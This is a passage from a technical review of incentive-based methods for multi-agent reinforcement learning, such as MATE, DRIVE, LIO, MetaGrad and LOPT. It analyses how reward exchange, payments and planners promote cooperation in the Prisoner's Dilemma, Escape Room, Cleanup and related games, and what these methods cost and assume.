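Agreeing on a token value mattered more with six agents. The share of own-colour coins was 50% when agents continued from the agreed value, but 18% when they adjusted their tokens without agreeing. MATE reached 39%, and the 50% figure is too uncertain to show a clear advantage over MATE. Harvest was a weak test of the method because naive learners earned almost as much as agents using MEDIATE.

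The method assumes that the agents have similar and reasonably accurate estimates of future reward. Hiding the individual tokens also makes it hard to check them, so an agent that enters an enormous token can raise the average for everyone.

### Exchanging reward differences

DRIVE (Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange), the rule that Altmann and colleagues proposed in 2026, has no token to choose. Agents exchange the differences between their rewards:

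1. Every agent acts and receives its extrinsic reward.
2. An agent that did at least as well as it expected reports the reward to its neighbours. This is its request.
3. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own average reward so far in that round of training, and sends back the difference.
4. The agent that made the request adds the lowest difference it gets back to its own reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it calculated from its own reward.

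Suppose a defector keeps exploiting a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The defector earns 4 and reports it. The cooperator has been earning 0 on average, so it replies with 0 − 4 = −4. This reply is added to the defector's reward and subtracted from the cooperator's, leaving the defector with 4 − 4 = 0 and the cooperator with 0 − (−4) = 4. The exchange has swapped the temptation payoff, T, with the sucker's payoff, S. When both agents cooperate or both defect, they earn the same amount, so the difference is zero and they keep their original payoffs of 3 each for cooperating or 1 each for defecting.

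| Player's move / other player's move | Player's reward, no exchange | With MATE, token x | With DRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | 3 | 3 + 2x | 3 |
| Defect / cooperate | 4 | 4 − x | 0 |
| Cooperate / defect | 0 | x | 4 |
| Defect / defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With DRIVE, cooperating is a dominant strategy because it earns more than defecting whether the other agent cooperates (3 rather than 0) or defects (4 rather than 1). The same holds in any Prisoner's Dilemma, because the game's original payoff for mutual cooperation (R) is always higher than the payoff for cooperating with a defector (S), and the payoff for defecting against a cooperator (T) is always higher than the payoff for mutual defection (P).

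The proof relies on the averages having settled. When only one of two agents makes a request, that agent always ends up with the other's average reward, because the rule cancels whatever it earned. Suppose two agents have cooperated for so long that both average 3, and one of them defects once. It earns 4, receives a transfer of 3 − 4 = −1, and ends up with 3, the same as if it had cooperated. The defector loses reward only as repeated defection lowers the victim's average. Altmann and colleagues chose averages so that one lucky or unlucky step would not cause a large transfer.

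DRIVE has an advantage over fixed tokens because its incentives adjust to the size of the rewards. If every payoff in the example becomes ten times larger, the smallest workable token rises from 1 to 10, whereas the differences that DRIVE agents exchange grow tenfold automatically. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the differences unchanged. Altmann and colleagues prove that cooperation remains dominant under such changes if the changes affect all agents equally. DRIVE also sustained cooperation in their experiments with changing rewards.

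Comparing rewards this way makes most sense when agents have similar roles. If one agent in the two-agent Escape Room always pulls the lever for −1 and the other always leaves by the door for 10, DRIVE would swap those rewards, so the agent leaving by the door would get −1. The tax described earlier gives the agents 8 and 1, which makes both roles worth taking. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory assumes agents of the same kind.

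DRIVE also creates extra reward in larger groups. If a defector earning 4 exploits two neighbours that average 0, it loses 4 points, but each neighbour gains 4.

### What happens if an agent breaks the rule

The main objection to exchange rules is that agents may not follow them or report honestly. In gifting, the environment carries out the transfer, whereas in MATE and DRIVE, each agent adjusts the reward it learns from, using messages that others cannot check. This is not a problem if one developer builds all the agents and installs the rule in each, but an owner may gain by leaving the rule out if the agents have different owners.

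Altmann and colleagues examine this objection in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. A defector that makes no request gets no response, so it keeps its 4 points and leaves its victim with 0, as it also does if the victim does not respond. If neither agent takes part, they face the original dilemma.

They argue that an agent that withholds requests still loses out, because it gives up the chance to benefit from the exchange. But a response raises an agent's reward only if its neighbour's average is higher than what the agent just earned. An exploiter has just earned more than that average, so it gains nothing from a response. Under this rule, an agent does best to report only its bad results.

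Altmann and colleagues' reply is stronger for larger groups. A defector that makes a request adds the lowest response to its reward, so one honest victim is enough to penalise it, even if others stay silent, and the penalty doesn't shrink as the group grows. If agents can communicate only with their neighbours, penalising a defector requires at least one honest neighbour that its behaviour harms. They therefore expect cooperation to weaken gradually as more agents stop responding, rather than collapse as soon as one does.

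That addresses missing responses but not missing requests, because a defector still has to report its own success before anyone can penalise it. Altmann and colleagues concede that no scheme based on self-reported signals can influence agents that always defect and never make requests, and that false responses can undermine cooperation. Using the lowest response makes false responses more harmful, since the rule that lets a single honest victim penalise a defector also lets a single liar penalise an innocent agent.

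Phan and colleagues tested some of these failures in MATE by making one agent break the rule. That agent either left the exchange completely, sent no tokens of its own, or ignored the replies. In four-agent Coin, each change reduced cooperation, though the group still did better than naive learners. In twelve-agent Harvest, none had a noticeable effect. When messages were lost, cooperation in Coin fell even at a 10% failure rate, while Harvest was largely unaffected up to 40%.

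The tests suggest that a group, particularly a large one, can cope with an occasional faulty agent. The tests are less informative about selfish agents, because Phan and colleagues measured how the group did and not whether the rule-breaker gained. They also chose the rule-breaker in advance, so the other agents could not learn to break the rule too.

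## Does the incentive-giver need to know how the others learn?

Exchange rules let an agent avoid modelling how others learn, but only if every agent has the rule built in. LIO, MetaGrad and the 2018 planner don't need a shared rule. They calculate how a payment will change a recipient's next update, which requires the access to recipients' parameters that their designers gave them. Agents with different owners may not grant this access. Baumann and colleagues call the assumption of access restrictive, since agents in adversarial settings may have reason to hide their inner workings. IQ-Flow and LOPT report good results without this access, which raises the question of whether the calculation is useful enough to justify requiring it.

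### What each method has to know

An incentive-giver can know what recipients see and do, what rewards they get, and how they learn from those rewards. Knowing how they learn means knowing their learning rule, step size and current parameters.

| Incentive-giver | Recipients' behaviour | Recipients' rewards | How recipients update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a give-reward action | Positions and actions | Not used | Not used |
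| Planner trained by standard reinforcement learning | Full state, all actions | Total only | Not used |
| LOPT | Full state, all actions | Each agent's | Not used |
| IQ-Flow | All observations and actions | Each agent's | Not used |
| LIO with modelled opponents | Observations and actions | Each recipient's | Rule known, parameters estimated |
| LIO, MetaGrad, 2018 planner | Observations and actions | Each recipient's | Rule, step size and parameters known |

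Every method in the table needs to see what recipients do, because a payer cannot reward cleaning that it does not notice. Yang and colleagues go further, arguing that wherever paying others is feasible, a rational payer must already be able to observe or estimate what the recipients see, do and earn. That seems too strong. An agent that pays another to pull a lever has to see the lever move, but it can find a sufficient payment by trial and error without knowing what the other agent saw or earned.

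LIO also depends less on the recipient's own rewards than the table suggests. A policy-gradient update sums the effects of all the rewards that followed an action, so an extra unit of incentive changes the update by the same amount whatever rewards the recipient got from the game. LIO needs those game rewards only if it has to predict the recipient's new policy instead of observing it.

Training can use some of this knowledge even when the incentive function does not take it as an input. In the simulated economy, MetaGrad's planner does not observe the agents' private skills or utility functions, but Yang, Wang and colleagues train it by replicating the whole calculation from tax to after-tax reward, which includes the utility function. After training, the incentive functions of LIO and MetaGrad compute payments from observations and actions, without access to the recipients' parameters.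 A developer could therefore train an incentive-giver on agents it controls and deploy it among agents it does not control, provided the new agents respond similarly.

### Payers that could not trace the effect of a payment

The main evidence for modelling the recipients' learning is that payers do badly without it. In Escape Room, agents with a give-reward action had erratic results, even though Yang and colleagues tuned the learning rate and exploration separately for each method. The fixed payments they tried, 1.1, 1.5 and 2, all exceed the penalty for pulling the lever, so the agents must have had trouble learning when to pay.

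An asymmetric version of the game isolates this problem by making one agent the payer and the other the recipient. Only the payer can use the door, where it earns 10 if the recipient pulls the lever. It loses reward at every step until then. The recipient loses 1 by moving and can never earn anything from the game itself. The payer sees the recipient's current action before choosing its own, and the best combined reward is 9. Yang and colleagues compared five kinds of payer:

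| Payer | Models the recipient's learning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LIO | Yes | Quickly came close to 9 |
| LIO, one-episode variant | Yes | Lower reward for the payer, more variation, larger payments than necessary |
| LOLA with a give-reward action | Yes | Cooperation in 2 of 20 runs |
| Two-timescale learner | No | Reached cooperation, but much more slowly than LIO |
| Policy gradient with a give-reward action | No | No cooperation |

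A payer can have an exact model of how the recipient learns and still do badly if it represents payments awkwardly or does not check their effect. LOLA differentiates through the recipient's update, yet it failed in 18 of 20 runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of shaping another agent with fixed-size payments sent as discrete actions. The one-episode variant of LIO also did badly despite having a full model of the recipient. It uses the same episode to update the recipient's policy and its own incentive function, with a statistical correction for the change in policy, whereas standard LIO first measures how the updated recipient behaves in a new episode.

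The two-timescale learner is the more interesting exception because it succeeded without a model. It keeps its own policy fixed for an "epoch" of many episodes while the recipient learns, then updates that policy using its average extrinsic reward in a set of test episodes. This solves the timing problem, since the benefit of a payment now arrives before the payer's next update. However, the payer learns from only one number per epoch. LIO plays two episodes for each update of its incentive function, so if an epoch lasted 100 episodes, LIO could make 50 updates in the time the two-timescale learner took to make one.

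To keep epochs short, Yang and colleagues paired the two-timescale learner with a fast recipient, a tabular Q-learner, which stores a separate value for every situation and action. The other payers faced a policy-gradient recipient, so the comparison does not measure exactly how much time LIO's model saves. It still shows that a payer can manage without knowing how the recipient learns if it takes more time. The researchers also note that the two-timescale method, as they built it, works only in the asymmetric game with two agents.

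Yang, Wang and colleagues ran a closer comparison, using a planner trained by standard reinforcement learning. In the version with continuous payments, the planner's neural network had almost the same structure as MetaGrad's, so the main difference was how it learned. In the version with discrete payments, the planner chose one of two, three or five possible amounts for each of the three places an agent could go. With two amounts, 0 and 1.1, there are only eight possible assignments, and paying 1.1 for the lever and nothing for the other two places is nearly ideal.

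Neither version solved the game reliably. Only one of the eight runs succeeded, and it used the same random seed as the search for good training settings. That search started from 128 combinations of settings and repeatedly discarded the worse half, so it may just have found settings that suited that seed. There were only eight assignments to choose from, so the number of options cannot explain the failure.

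Yang, Wang and colleagues explain that the planner can learn only by luck, because the agents respond to payments only in later episodes. A payment in one episode has to change the agents' behaviour, and the planner then has to happen to repeat that payment in a later episode, when the improved behaviour earns it a high reward. They also subtract their planner's payments from its reward immediately. Within an episode, paying 1.1 to each of two agents costs the planner 2.2 and brings in nothing, so each update tends to lower the payments before the agents have had time to respond.

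### Why LOPT could succeed without a model

LOPT's tax planner also learns by policy gradient without calculating how a tax will change the agents' updates, so the same argument should apply to it. Yet Hua and colleagues report that it solved Escape Room with two and three agents. They did not run the planner that failed, which Yang, Wang and colleagues tested with five and ten agents. The two results come from different code and games, but several differences between the planners could explain why only one succeeded.

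In LOPT, the planner's reward is the group's total reward, which taxes and allowances leave unchanged when they balance. A separate penalty applies only if they do not balance over the episode. The planner therefore has no immediate incentive to stop transferring reward before the agents respond.

A more important difference may be what the planners do before they have learned anything. LOPT's network sets each tax rate between 0 and 1, and sets the allowances as shares that add up to 1. An untrained network's outputs are usually near the middle of their range, so the tax rates start at about 50% and the shares start equal. In the two-agent game, suppose one agent pulls the lever for −1 and the other leaves by the door with 10. The tax takes 5 from the agent at the door and refunds 0.5 to the agent at the lever, which leaves 4.5 to share, or 2.25 each. The agent at the lever ends up with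 −0.5 + 2.25 = 1.75.

From the start, then, pulling the lever earns an agent more than staying put. In the three-agent game, each agent at the lever ends up with about 0.83 under the same rates. Both figures would stay above zero even if the planner kept half of the revenue instead of distributing it.

The planner that failed starts with no such advantage. Before training, it is as likely to favour staying put as pulling the lever, so on average its payments give an agent no reason to choose either. LOPT's allowances, however, come from the group's earnings, and the group earns something only when enough agents cooperate. LOPT's success in Escape Room may therefore come as much from built-in profit-sharing as from what the planner learned. Running the game with an untrained planner whose rates never change could test this.

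Early success also gives the planner something to learn from. Yang, Wang and colleagues make a similar point about their simulated economy, where standard reinforcement learning did much less badly than in Escape Room. Agents in the economy earn income at any tax rate, so the planner always receives a signal that depends on their behaviour, whereas payments below the threshold in Escape Room produce no signal.

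The number of agents is a less convincing explanation. If every agent picks one of the three places at random, somebody gets out on the first move 22% of the time with two agents and 11% with three. The chance is 43% in the five-agent game and 20% in the ten-agent game, so agents were not less likely to succeed by accident in the games the failed planner faced. A larger group may still make it harder for a planner to work out which payment helped.

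LOPT's higher learning rate could also account for some of its speed. Hua and colleagues set it to ten times the rate they used for LIO, whose settings they took from earlier work. They had not released their code when they published the 2025 version, which makes these explanations harder to check.

### Estimates in place of exact knowledge

An incentive-giver that cannot read the other agents' parameters can estimate them from the agents' actions. Yang and colleagues built a version of LIO that does this. After each episode, it looks for the parameters that make another agent's observed actions most likely. It then uses those parameters to simulate that agent's next update, and adjusts its own incentive function as if the simulated update were the real one.

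This version solved Escape Room more slowly than standard LIO. When Hua and colleagues later ran it, it also came close to the maximum, with the same occasional relapses into selfish behaviour as standard LIO. Knowing the exact parameters therefore helps but isn't essential, at least in this game.

Policies are easy to estimate in Escape Room. Each agent can be in one of three positions and chooses among three moves, so a modest number of episodes reveals most of what it does. In Cleanup, the payer would have to reconstruct a network that turns images into actions, and Yang and colleagues did not test this version there. Foerster and colleagues found that LOLA agents performed worse in Coin when they had to estimate each other's policies, which suggests that estimates may be much less adequate in larger games.

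The version with estimates still relies on a good deal of privileged information, including the recipients' observations and rewards and the fact that they learn by policy gradient. Baumann and colleagues proposed the same kind of estimate for their planner but left testing it to future work. Yang, Wang and colleagues say that MetaGrad could use models trained to imitate the agents' observed behaviour, but in their experiments it used the agents' real parameters and gradients.

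#### A test of noise

Baumann and colleagues ran a version of their planner that used estimates from the games the players played instead of the exact expected rewards. This limited the planner's information about rewards, but did not test whether it needs to know how the players learn. The table gives the rate of mutual cooperation at the end of training and the average incentives per round.

| Game | Mutual cooperation, exact values | Mutual cooperation, estimated values | Incentives per round, exact values | Incentives per round, estimated values |
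|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 98.7% | 61.3% | 0.77 | 3.31 |
| Chicken | 99.0% | 52.2% | 0.41 | 2.65 |
| Stag Hunt | 99.1% | 96.0% | 0.45 | 4.89 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the planner lost much of its effect, and cooperation rates varied by around 20 percentage points between runs. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the planner stayed effective in Stag Hunt because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium there, so even imperfect incentives can lead the players to it.

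However, the planner still knew how the players learned. Its update formula contains each player's step size and the gradient of each player's policy, just as the exact version does. The planner lacked only precision. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, when both players cooperate 25% of the time, the true rate at which welfare rises with player 1's parameter is 0.375. An estimate from a single game is 3 or 4.5 if player 1 cooperates and −1 or −0.5 if it defects. Three out of four single-game estimates therefore have the wrong sign, and only the average over many games is right.

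The estimated version has another source of noise because it treats the planner's incentives as random actions and learns which of them preceded good results. LIO and MetaGrad instead compute directly how a change in the incentive function changes each payment, which may partly explain why they coped with noisy experience in longer games. The drop to 61.3% and 52.2% is weak evidence about what would happen if the planner assumed the wrong learning rule.

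#### Methods that ignore the learning rule

IQ-Flow is designed not to use the agents' learning rules, but its experiments are narrow evidence that it works with any kind of learner. The recipients learned by policy gradient in the matrix games and Escape Room, and by actor-critic, a form of policy gradient, in Cleanup. LIO and MetaGrad also succeeded with these kinds of recipient.

Guresti and colleagues did relax another requirement by replacing the planners' special signal for cleaning with a record of which action, out of all those possible, each agent had chosen. MetaGrad and IQ-Flow both still did well in Cleanup, so their designers did not have to single out cleaning in advance.

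### When recipients are not naive learners

Yang and colleagues, Baumann and colleagues, and Yang, Wang and colleagues all gave their model-based payers the recipients' correct learning rule. The version of LIO with modelled opponents could misestimate a recipient's parameters, but it still used the correct rule for how they change. The direct test would be to pair a payer that assumes its recipient learns by policy gradient with a recipient that learns some other way. Yang, Wang and colleagues derive a form of MetaGrad for recipients that learn action values, but that planner would also be given the correct rule.

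Some errors in the planner's model of the players should do little harm. In the 2018 planner's formula, a player's step size only multiplies the estimated benefit of paying that player. At the start of the Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, the benefit of an extra unit of bonus is about 20 times the amount that the planner's objective deducts for it. A planner that underestimated the step sizes by a factor of ten would therefore still raise the bonus. More generally, the model has to get the direction of the effect right, and almost any reward-seeking learner will do more of what it is paid for.

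Errors of direction are more likely when recipients have models of their own. For example, when two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner, a problem that *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) calls inconsistency. One remedy is to add levels, so that a second-order agent assumes its partner is an ordinary LOLA agent, a third-order agent assumes a second-order partner, and so on. The paper's own method, Consistent LOLA, trains neural networks to produce a pair of updates in which each agent correctly anticipates what the other will do.

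Willi and colleagues varied the assumed step size in a simple two-player game and measured the mismatch between what agents assume their partners do and what the partners actually do. A mismatch of zero means both agents are right about each other.

| Assumed step size | LOLA | Sixth-order LOLA | Consistent LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 131,072 | Practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.000002 | Practically 0 |
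| 0.01 | 0.00001 | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

A LOLA agent that takes small steps behaves much like a naive learner, so assuming that it is one is nearly correct. The part of its update that comes from shaping its partner shrinks with the square of the step size, while the ordinary part shrinks only in proportion to the step size. With large steps, the assumption fails badly, and more levels of reasoning make the failure worse. Step sizes in different games are not directly comparable, so the table does not give a safe step size for other settings.

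Willi and colleagues prove that consistent agents, whose beliefs about each other's learning are correct, can still drift away from stable fixed points, which are outcomes that gradient learners would normally settle into. Earlier researchers had suspected that LOLA can do this because of its false assumption about how the other agent learns. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, consistent agents earned close to the best total payoff but did not learn tit-for-tat, which LOLA agents do learn despite that assumption.

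None of these agents pay one another, and the criticism applies less directly to agents that do. A LIO agent's policy receives the payments, and that policy is a naive learner. However, a LIO agent does not account for the others also changing what they pay. A central planner that faces naive learners makes no such mistake. In explaining why the 2018 planner did worse than MetaGrad, Yang, Wang and colleagues mention that LOLA can produce aggressive attempts to force compliance, but that problem arises mainly when several LOLA agents interact.

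A recipient that anticipated the giver's updates could cause more trouble. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the LIO proof, cooperating lowers the recipient's reward by 1 and raises the giver's by 2. Suppose the giver pays only for cooperation, expects a naive recipient with a step size of 0.01, and has a cost coefficient of 0.04. The giver calculates that raising the payment by one unit increases its next reward by 0.02. The charge for that unit is 0.04 times the recipient's rate of cooperation, so the giver raises its offer when the recipient cooperates less than half the time and lowers it when the recipient cooperates more.

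A naive recipient starts to cooperate more as soon as the offer passes 1, which eventually brings the offer back down. A strategic recipient could keep its cooperation just below 50% while the offer climbed to the ceiling of 3. It would then gain about 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1 per round compared with always defecting. The giver would lose about 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5 per round compared with paying nothing to a recipient that always defects.

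The giver would not correct its mistake by watching the recipient's behaviour after each update, because LIO takes the effect of payments on that behaviour from the assumed learning rule. It uses the new episode only to measure how the recipient's actions affect the giver. A payer that judged payments by their results, as the two-timescale learner does, would at least discover that the higher offers were not increasing cooperation. Willi and colleagues point to Model-Free Opponent Shaping, which has a similar advantage because it learns to influence a partner without assuming anything about the partner's learning algorithm.

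Recipients that adapt within an episode would pose a different problem. The agents that Weis and colleagues trained against a varied mix of partners can change their behaviour in response to earlier events in the episode, while their parameters stay the same. A payer that looked only at changes in parameters would miss this kind of adaptation. A payer that used ordinary reinforcement learning might do better with such recipients than with naive learners, because it could see the response to a payment before the episode ended. However, the agents in this experiment cooperated without payments, so it does not show how they would respond to an incentive.

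## What the payments cost, who gains and whether they can stop

A recipient that plans ahead can make a payer spend more than necessary. But some payments are unavoidable even when every recipient simply does what earns it the most, and the size of these payments depends on the game.

### The least that a trusted outsider must pay

*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) considers an outsider that wants the players of a game to reach a certain outcome. The outsider can only promise extra rewards for particular outcomes; it cannot change the rules, forbid a move or fine anyone. It sees what every player does, and the players trust it to pay. The players need only be rational enough to avoid dominated strategies, meaning those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse.

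Such promises can cost nothing, because the outsider pays only if the specified outcome occurs. In the paper's opening example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast one gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If they share a provider, each gets half as much, which is 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. The outsider wants them to use different providers, so it promises agent 1 a reward of 10 if both choose the fast one, and agent 2 a reward of 10 if both choose the slow one. Whatever the other does, agent 1 now does best with the fast provider and agent 2 with the slow one. They therefore choose different providers, and the outsider pays neither reward.

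For any single outcome z of a finite game, Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that the lowest possible price is

k(z) = Σᵢ maxₓᵢ [Uᵢ(xᵢ, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)]

Here Uᵢ is player i's payoff, zᵢ is the move that the outsider wants from player i, and z₋ᵢ is what it wants from the others. The maximum runs over all the moves xᵢ that player i could make. The price is therefore the sum of the most each player could gain by deviating alone. When everyone complies, the outsider has to pay each player that amount. It must also promise enough to players who comply while somebody else deviates, but it never has to make those payments.

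In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the 2018 planner experiments, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, but a lone defector gets 4, so mutual cooperation costs 1 per player, or 2 per round. In that paper's version of Chicken, a lone defector gets 3.5 instead of 3, so the cost is 1 per round. In its Stag Hunt, a lone defector gets only 2, so the cost is 0. The cost depends only on greed, the extra reward for defecting while the other player cooperates. To remove fear, the outsider promises to compensate anyone who cooperates alone, and nobody claims that money if both players cooperate.

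An outsider that counts its payments in full does better by paying for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation earns the players 6 per round, or 4 after subtracting the payments, compared with 2 under mutual defection. In Chicken, mutual cooperation also earns them 6, but subtracting the payment of 1 leaves 5, which is less than the 5.5 they already earn when one cooperates and the other defects.

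### What the 2018 planner spent

The planner that Baumann and colleagues built could also impose penalties, which Monderer and Tennenholtz rule out. It could therefore get below their price.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price per round, rewards only | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average incentives per round | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Average incentives per round, redistribution only | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
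| Mutual cooperation, no restriction | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Mutual cooperation, redistribution only | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Mutual cooperation after switching the planner off | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

The averages must measure the size of the incentives, counting rewards and penalties alike, because incentives under redistribution always sum to zero, yet their reported average is positive. The averages are not quite comparable with the theoretical price, which an outsider pays in every round once the players comply. The planner's incentives fell towards zero as defection became rare, so its averages mostly reflect the early rounds, when it still had to get the players to cooperate.

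Most of the saving in the Prisoner's Dilemma comes from the planner's power to impose penalties. When both players cooperate in 98.7% of rounds, each defects in about 0.65%. Even at the maximum penalty of 3, their penalties would total only about 0.04 per round. A planner limited to rewards would have to keep paying 2, however well it had learned.

In Stag Hunt, the planner spent more than the theoretical minimum of zero. That minimum assumes players who work out at once that cooperating has become the better choice. Learners have to discover this by playing, and in the meantime the outsider has to make some of the payments it promised. Suppose the outsider promises 1 to any player who cooperates alone, and both players start by cooperating 25% of the time. Exactly one of them cooperates in 37.5% of rounds, so the outsider initially expects to pay 0.375 per round.

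#### Moving rewards without adding any

Baumann and colleagues also tested a revenue-neutral planner, which had to give one player whatever it took from the other and so needed no funds of its own. If such a planner treats the players alike, it can't favor either one when they make the same choice, so it can transfer reward only when one cooperates and the other defects.

Moving reward from one player to the other can be enough to make cooperation the better move. Suppose that when one player defects and the other cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner takes x from the defector and gives it to the cooperator. Against a cooperator, cooperating then earns 3 and defecting earns 4 − x. Against a defector, cooperating earns x and defecting earns 1. Cooperating is therefore better in both cases when x is greater than 1. The same transfer works in Stag Hunt, where defecting against a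 cooperator earns 2 − x and cooperating with a defector earns x.

Yet redistribution did much worse in Stag Hunt than in the other two games. Baumann and colleagues suggest that in Stag Hunt the planner mainly needs to make mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less attractive, which redistribution cannot do. In Chicken, the planner needs to stop one player from exploiting the other, which redistribution does easily. This explanation fits Chicken well, but it cannot fully explain Stag Hunt, where a large enough transfer makes cooperation the dominant strategy.

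In the Stag Hunt, the ten runs averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 45.3 percentage points. Seven runs at about 99% and three near zero would produce almost exactly those figures, so the planner probably succeeded completely in most runs and failed completely in the rest. This pattern suggests that the planner has limited time to influence the agents.

In Stag Hunt, the planner's incentive to encourage cooperation weakened as the players drifted towards defection. If the other player cooperates with probability q, one player's cooperation raises welfare at the rate 4q, which is 1 at the start, when q is 0.25, and only 0.2 once q has fallen to 0.05. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rate is always 2. The revenue-neutral planner was also less able to change the players' incentives. An unrestricted planner can reward cooperation by 3 and penalise defection by 3, a difference of 6, whereas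 a transfer of 3 makes a difference of only 3. Slower progress may also explain why cooperation reached 91.4% instead of 98.7% in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Switching the planner off

After 4,000 episodes, Baumann and colleagues switched the unrestricted planner off and let the players learn for another 4,000. Cooperation survived in Stag Hunt and collapsed in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They explain that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the original Stag Hunt game but not of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where players are tempted to defect again as soon as the planner is off.

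Monderer and Tennenholtz's theorem also implies that an outcome has a price of zero exactly when it is an equilibrium, since nobody then gains by deviating alone.

Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in Chicken either, yet 53.8% of it remained. The results varied by about 29 percentage points between runs, and the temptation to defect is only half as large as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so many pairs may still have been moving away from mutual cooperation when the runs ended. Welfare fell only slightly, from 5.995 to 5.728.

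A planner can therefore stop paying in both games, but it can leave only in Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it must keep monitoring the players and remain able to penalize them, even though it rarely does. A payer that can only reward, such as a LIO agent, cannot rely on penalties in this way.

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) examines how small payments can become when the target is already an equilibrium. No-regret learners do about as well on average, over time, as the best single strategy would have done. The paper shows that a fixed total budget is not enough to steer them, because they can meet that condition while playing a worse equilibrium in all but a limited number of rounds. It therefore lets the total grow without limit but requires the average payment per round to approach zero. For example, a planner that spent 1,000 over the first 10,000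 rounds and 10,000 over the first million would have averaged 0.1 and then 0.01. Under this condition, payments can steer no-regret learners to any pure equilibrium (one in which no player randomises) of a matrix game.

Zero is a reasonable estimate of the planner's long-run cost in Stag Hunt, as long as the planner can afford the initial payments. The result does not show that the planner can stop paying in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the outcome it wants there is not an equilibrium.

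### The same payment under different accounts

Reported scores depend on whether researchers count payments as a loss. Yang, Wang and colleagues subtract the planner's payments when they test MetaGrad. In Escape Room with n agents and m needed at the lever, the best possible score is

10(n − m) − m − m(1 + ε)

The last term is what the planner pays the agents at the lever, where ε is the small excess over 1. Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula gives the same total. With everyone else in place, an agent at the lever would gain 1 by staying put instead, and an agent at the door would gain nothing by moving, so the total is m. MetaGrad's scores of about 26 and 40 therefore mean that it came close to both the right behaviour and the lowest payments that would work.

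Payments between agents cancel out in LIO's scores but not in MetaGrad's. With two agents and one needed at the lever, the best score is therefore 9 by LIO's accounting and slightly less than 8 by MetaGrad's, although the agents do the same things.

How payments are counted can change whether cooperation appears worthwhile. With seven agents and six needed at the lever, the agents earn 10 − 6 = 4 in total. A LIO agent at the door could pay the other six just over 1 each and still keep almost 4, so everyone would gain. A planner that made similar payments and subtracted them from the agents' total would score about −2, worse than the 0 it would get by leaving all seven agents where they were. MetaGrad's method subtracts the planner's payments but doesn't count them as gains to the agents. That makes sense if the planner's funds have other uses and its objective doesn't include the payments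 agents receive, but it understates what the planner and the agents gain together.

#### When paying is almost free

LIO counts the cost of payments only when it trains the incentive function. Yang and colleagues set the cost coefficient, which weights this cost, to 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 in Escape Room and 0.0001 in Cleanup.

With a weight of 0 on payments, an agent's learning objective ignores what it gives away, and with a weight of 0.0001 it nearly does. An agent in Cleanup can pay its partner at most 2 per step, or 100 over a 50-step episode, and its objective would count this as a loss of only 0.01, a hundredth of an apple. The harvester's payments to the cleaner are therefore weak evidence that an agent would pay if its objective counted payments in full. The group's total doesn't resolve this, because it leaves out how much the harvester paid.

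The coefficient of 1 in Escape Room nominally counts the cost of payments in full, but it has little effect on training because Yang and colleagues trained the cost part of the objective with its own copy of Adam, an optimiser that scales each step by the recent size of the gradient. Multiplying the cost by ten would barely change Adam's steps. The learning rate matters much more, and they set it for the cost to a tenth of the rate for the benefit. The arrangement still worked. An agent that leaves by the door with 10 after paying its partner a little over 1 is clearly better off.

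Yang and colleagues call the coefficient a sensitive parameter. If it is too low, an agent may give rewards that serve no purpose, and if it is too high, the payments drop to zero at the start of training, before either side has learned what paying can achieve.

Like the 2018 planner, a LIO agent weighs the full cost of its payments against the benefit from only one update. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the LIO proof, with a step size of 0.01, a cost coefficient of 1 and a recipient that cooperates half the time, an extra unit of payment therefore appears to cost 25 times its benefit. In this game, any coefficient below 0.02 would let the payment grow, however often the recipient cooperates. Yang and colleagues suggest delaying the cost until the giver can measure the effect of its payments, but leave the design of such a mechanism to future work.

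### Who keeps the gain

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an LIO agent was paired with a naive learner. Because the naive learner cannot pay, the LIO agent defected while paying it to cooperate. Their joint reward was close to −3, which is better than the −4 of mutual defection but worse than the −2 of mutual cooperation.

Before any payment, the LIO agent gets 0 and the naive learner gets −3. The joint reward does not reveal how much the LIO agent paid, and the division depends entirely on that:

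| Payment for cooperating | LIO agent, net | Naive learner, net |
|---|---|---|
| No payment, both defect | −2 | −2 |
| 1.1 | −1.1 | −1.9 |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 |

With a payment just above 1, the LIO agent does almost as well as under mutual cooperation, while the naive learner gains next to nothing. A giver that limits its spending would be expected to pay about this much, but in this experiment the cost coefficient was 0 and payments could go as high as 3, so the agent's objective gave it no reason to stop at 1.1. It could have paid more than 2 and ended up worse off than if it had never paid. An agent that ignores what it spends may exploit its partner or be too generous, because its objective does not distinguish between the two.

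A recipient can also end up worse off by cooperating. In the asymmetric Escape Room, where only the payer can use the door, the recipient could always get 0 by staying put. Yang and colleagues found that its average reward, including payments, was between −1 and 0, so the payments made up for only part of the penalty for pulling the lever. They explain that larger payments early in training had given the recipient a strong habit of pulling it. As the recipient made fewer random moves, it might not rediscover that staying put had become better.

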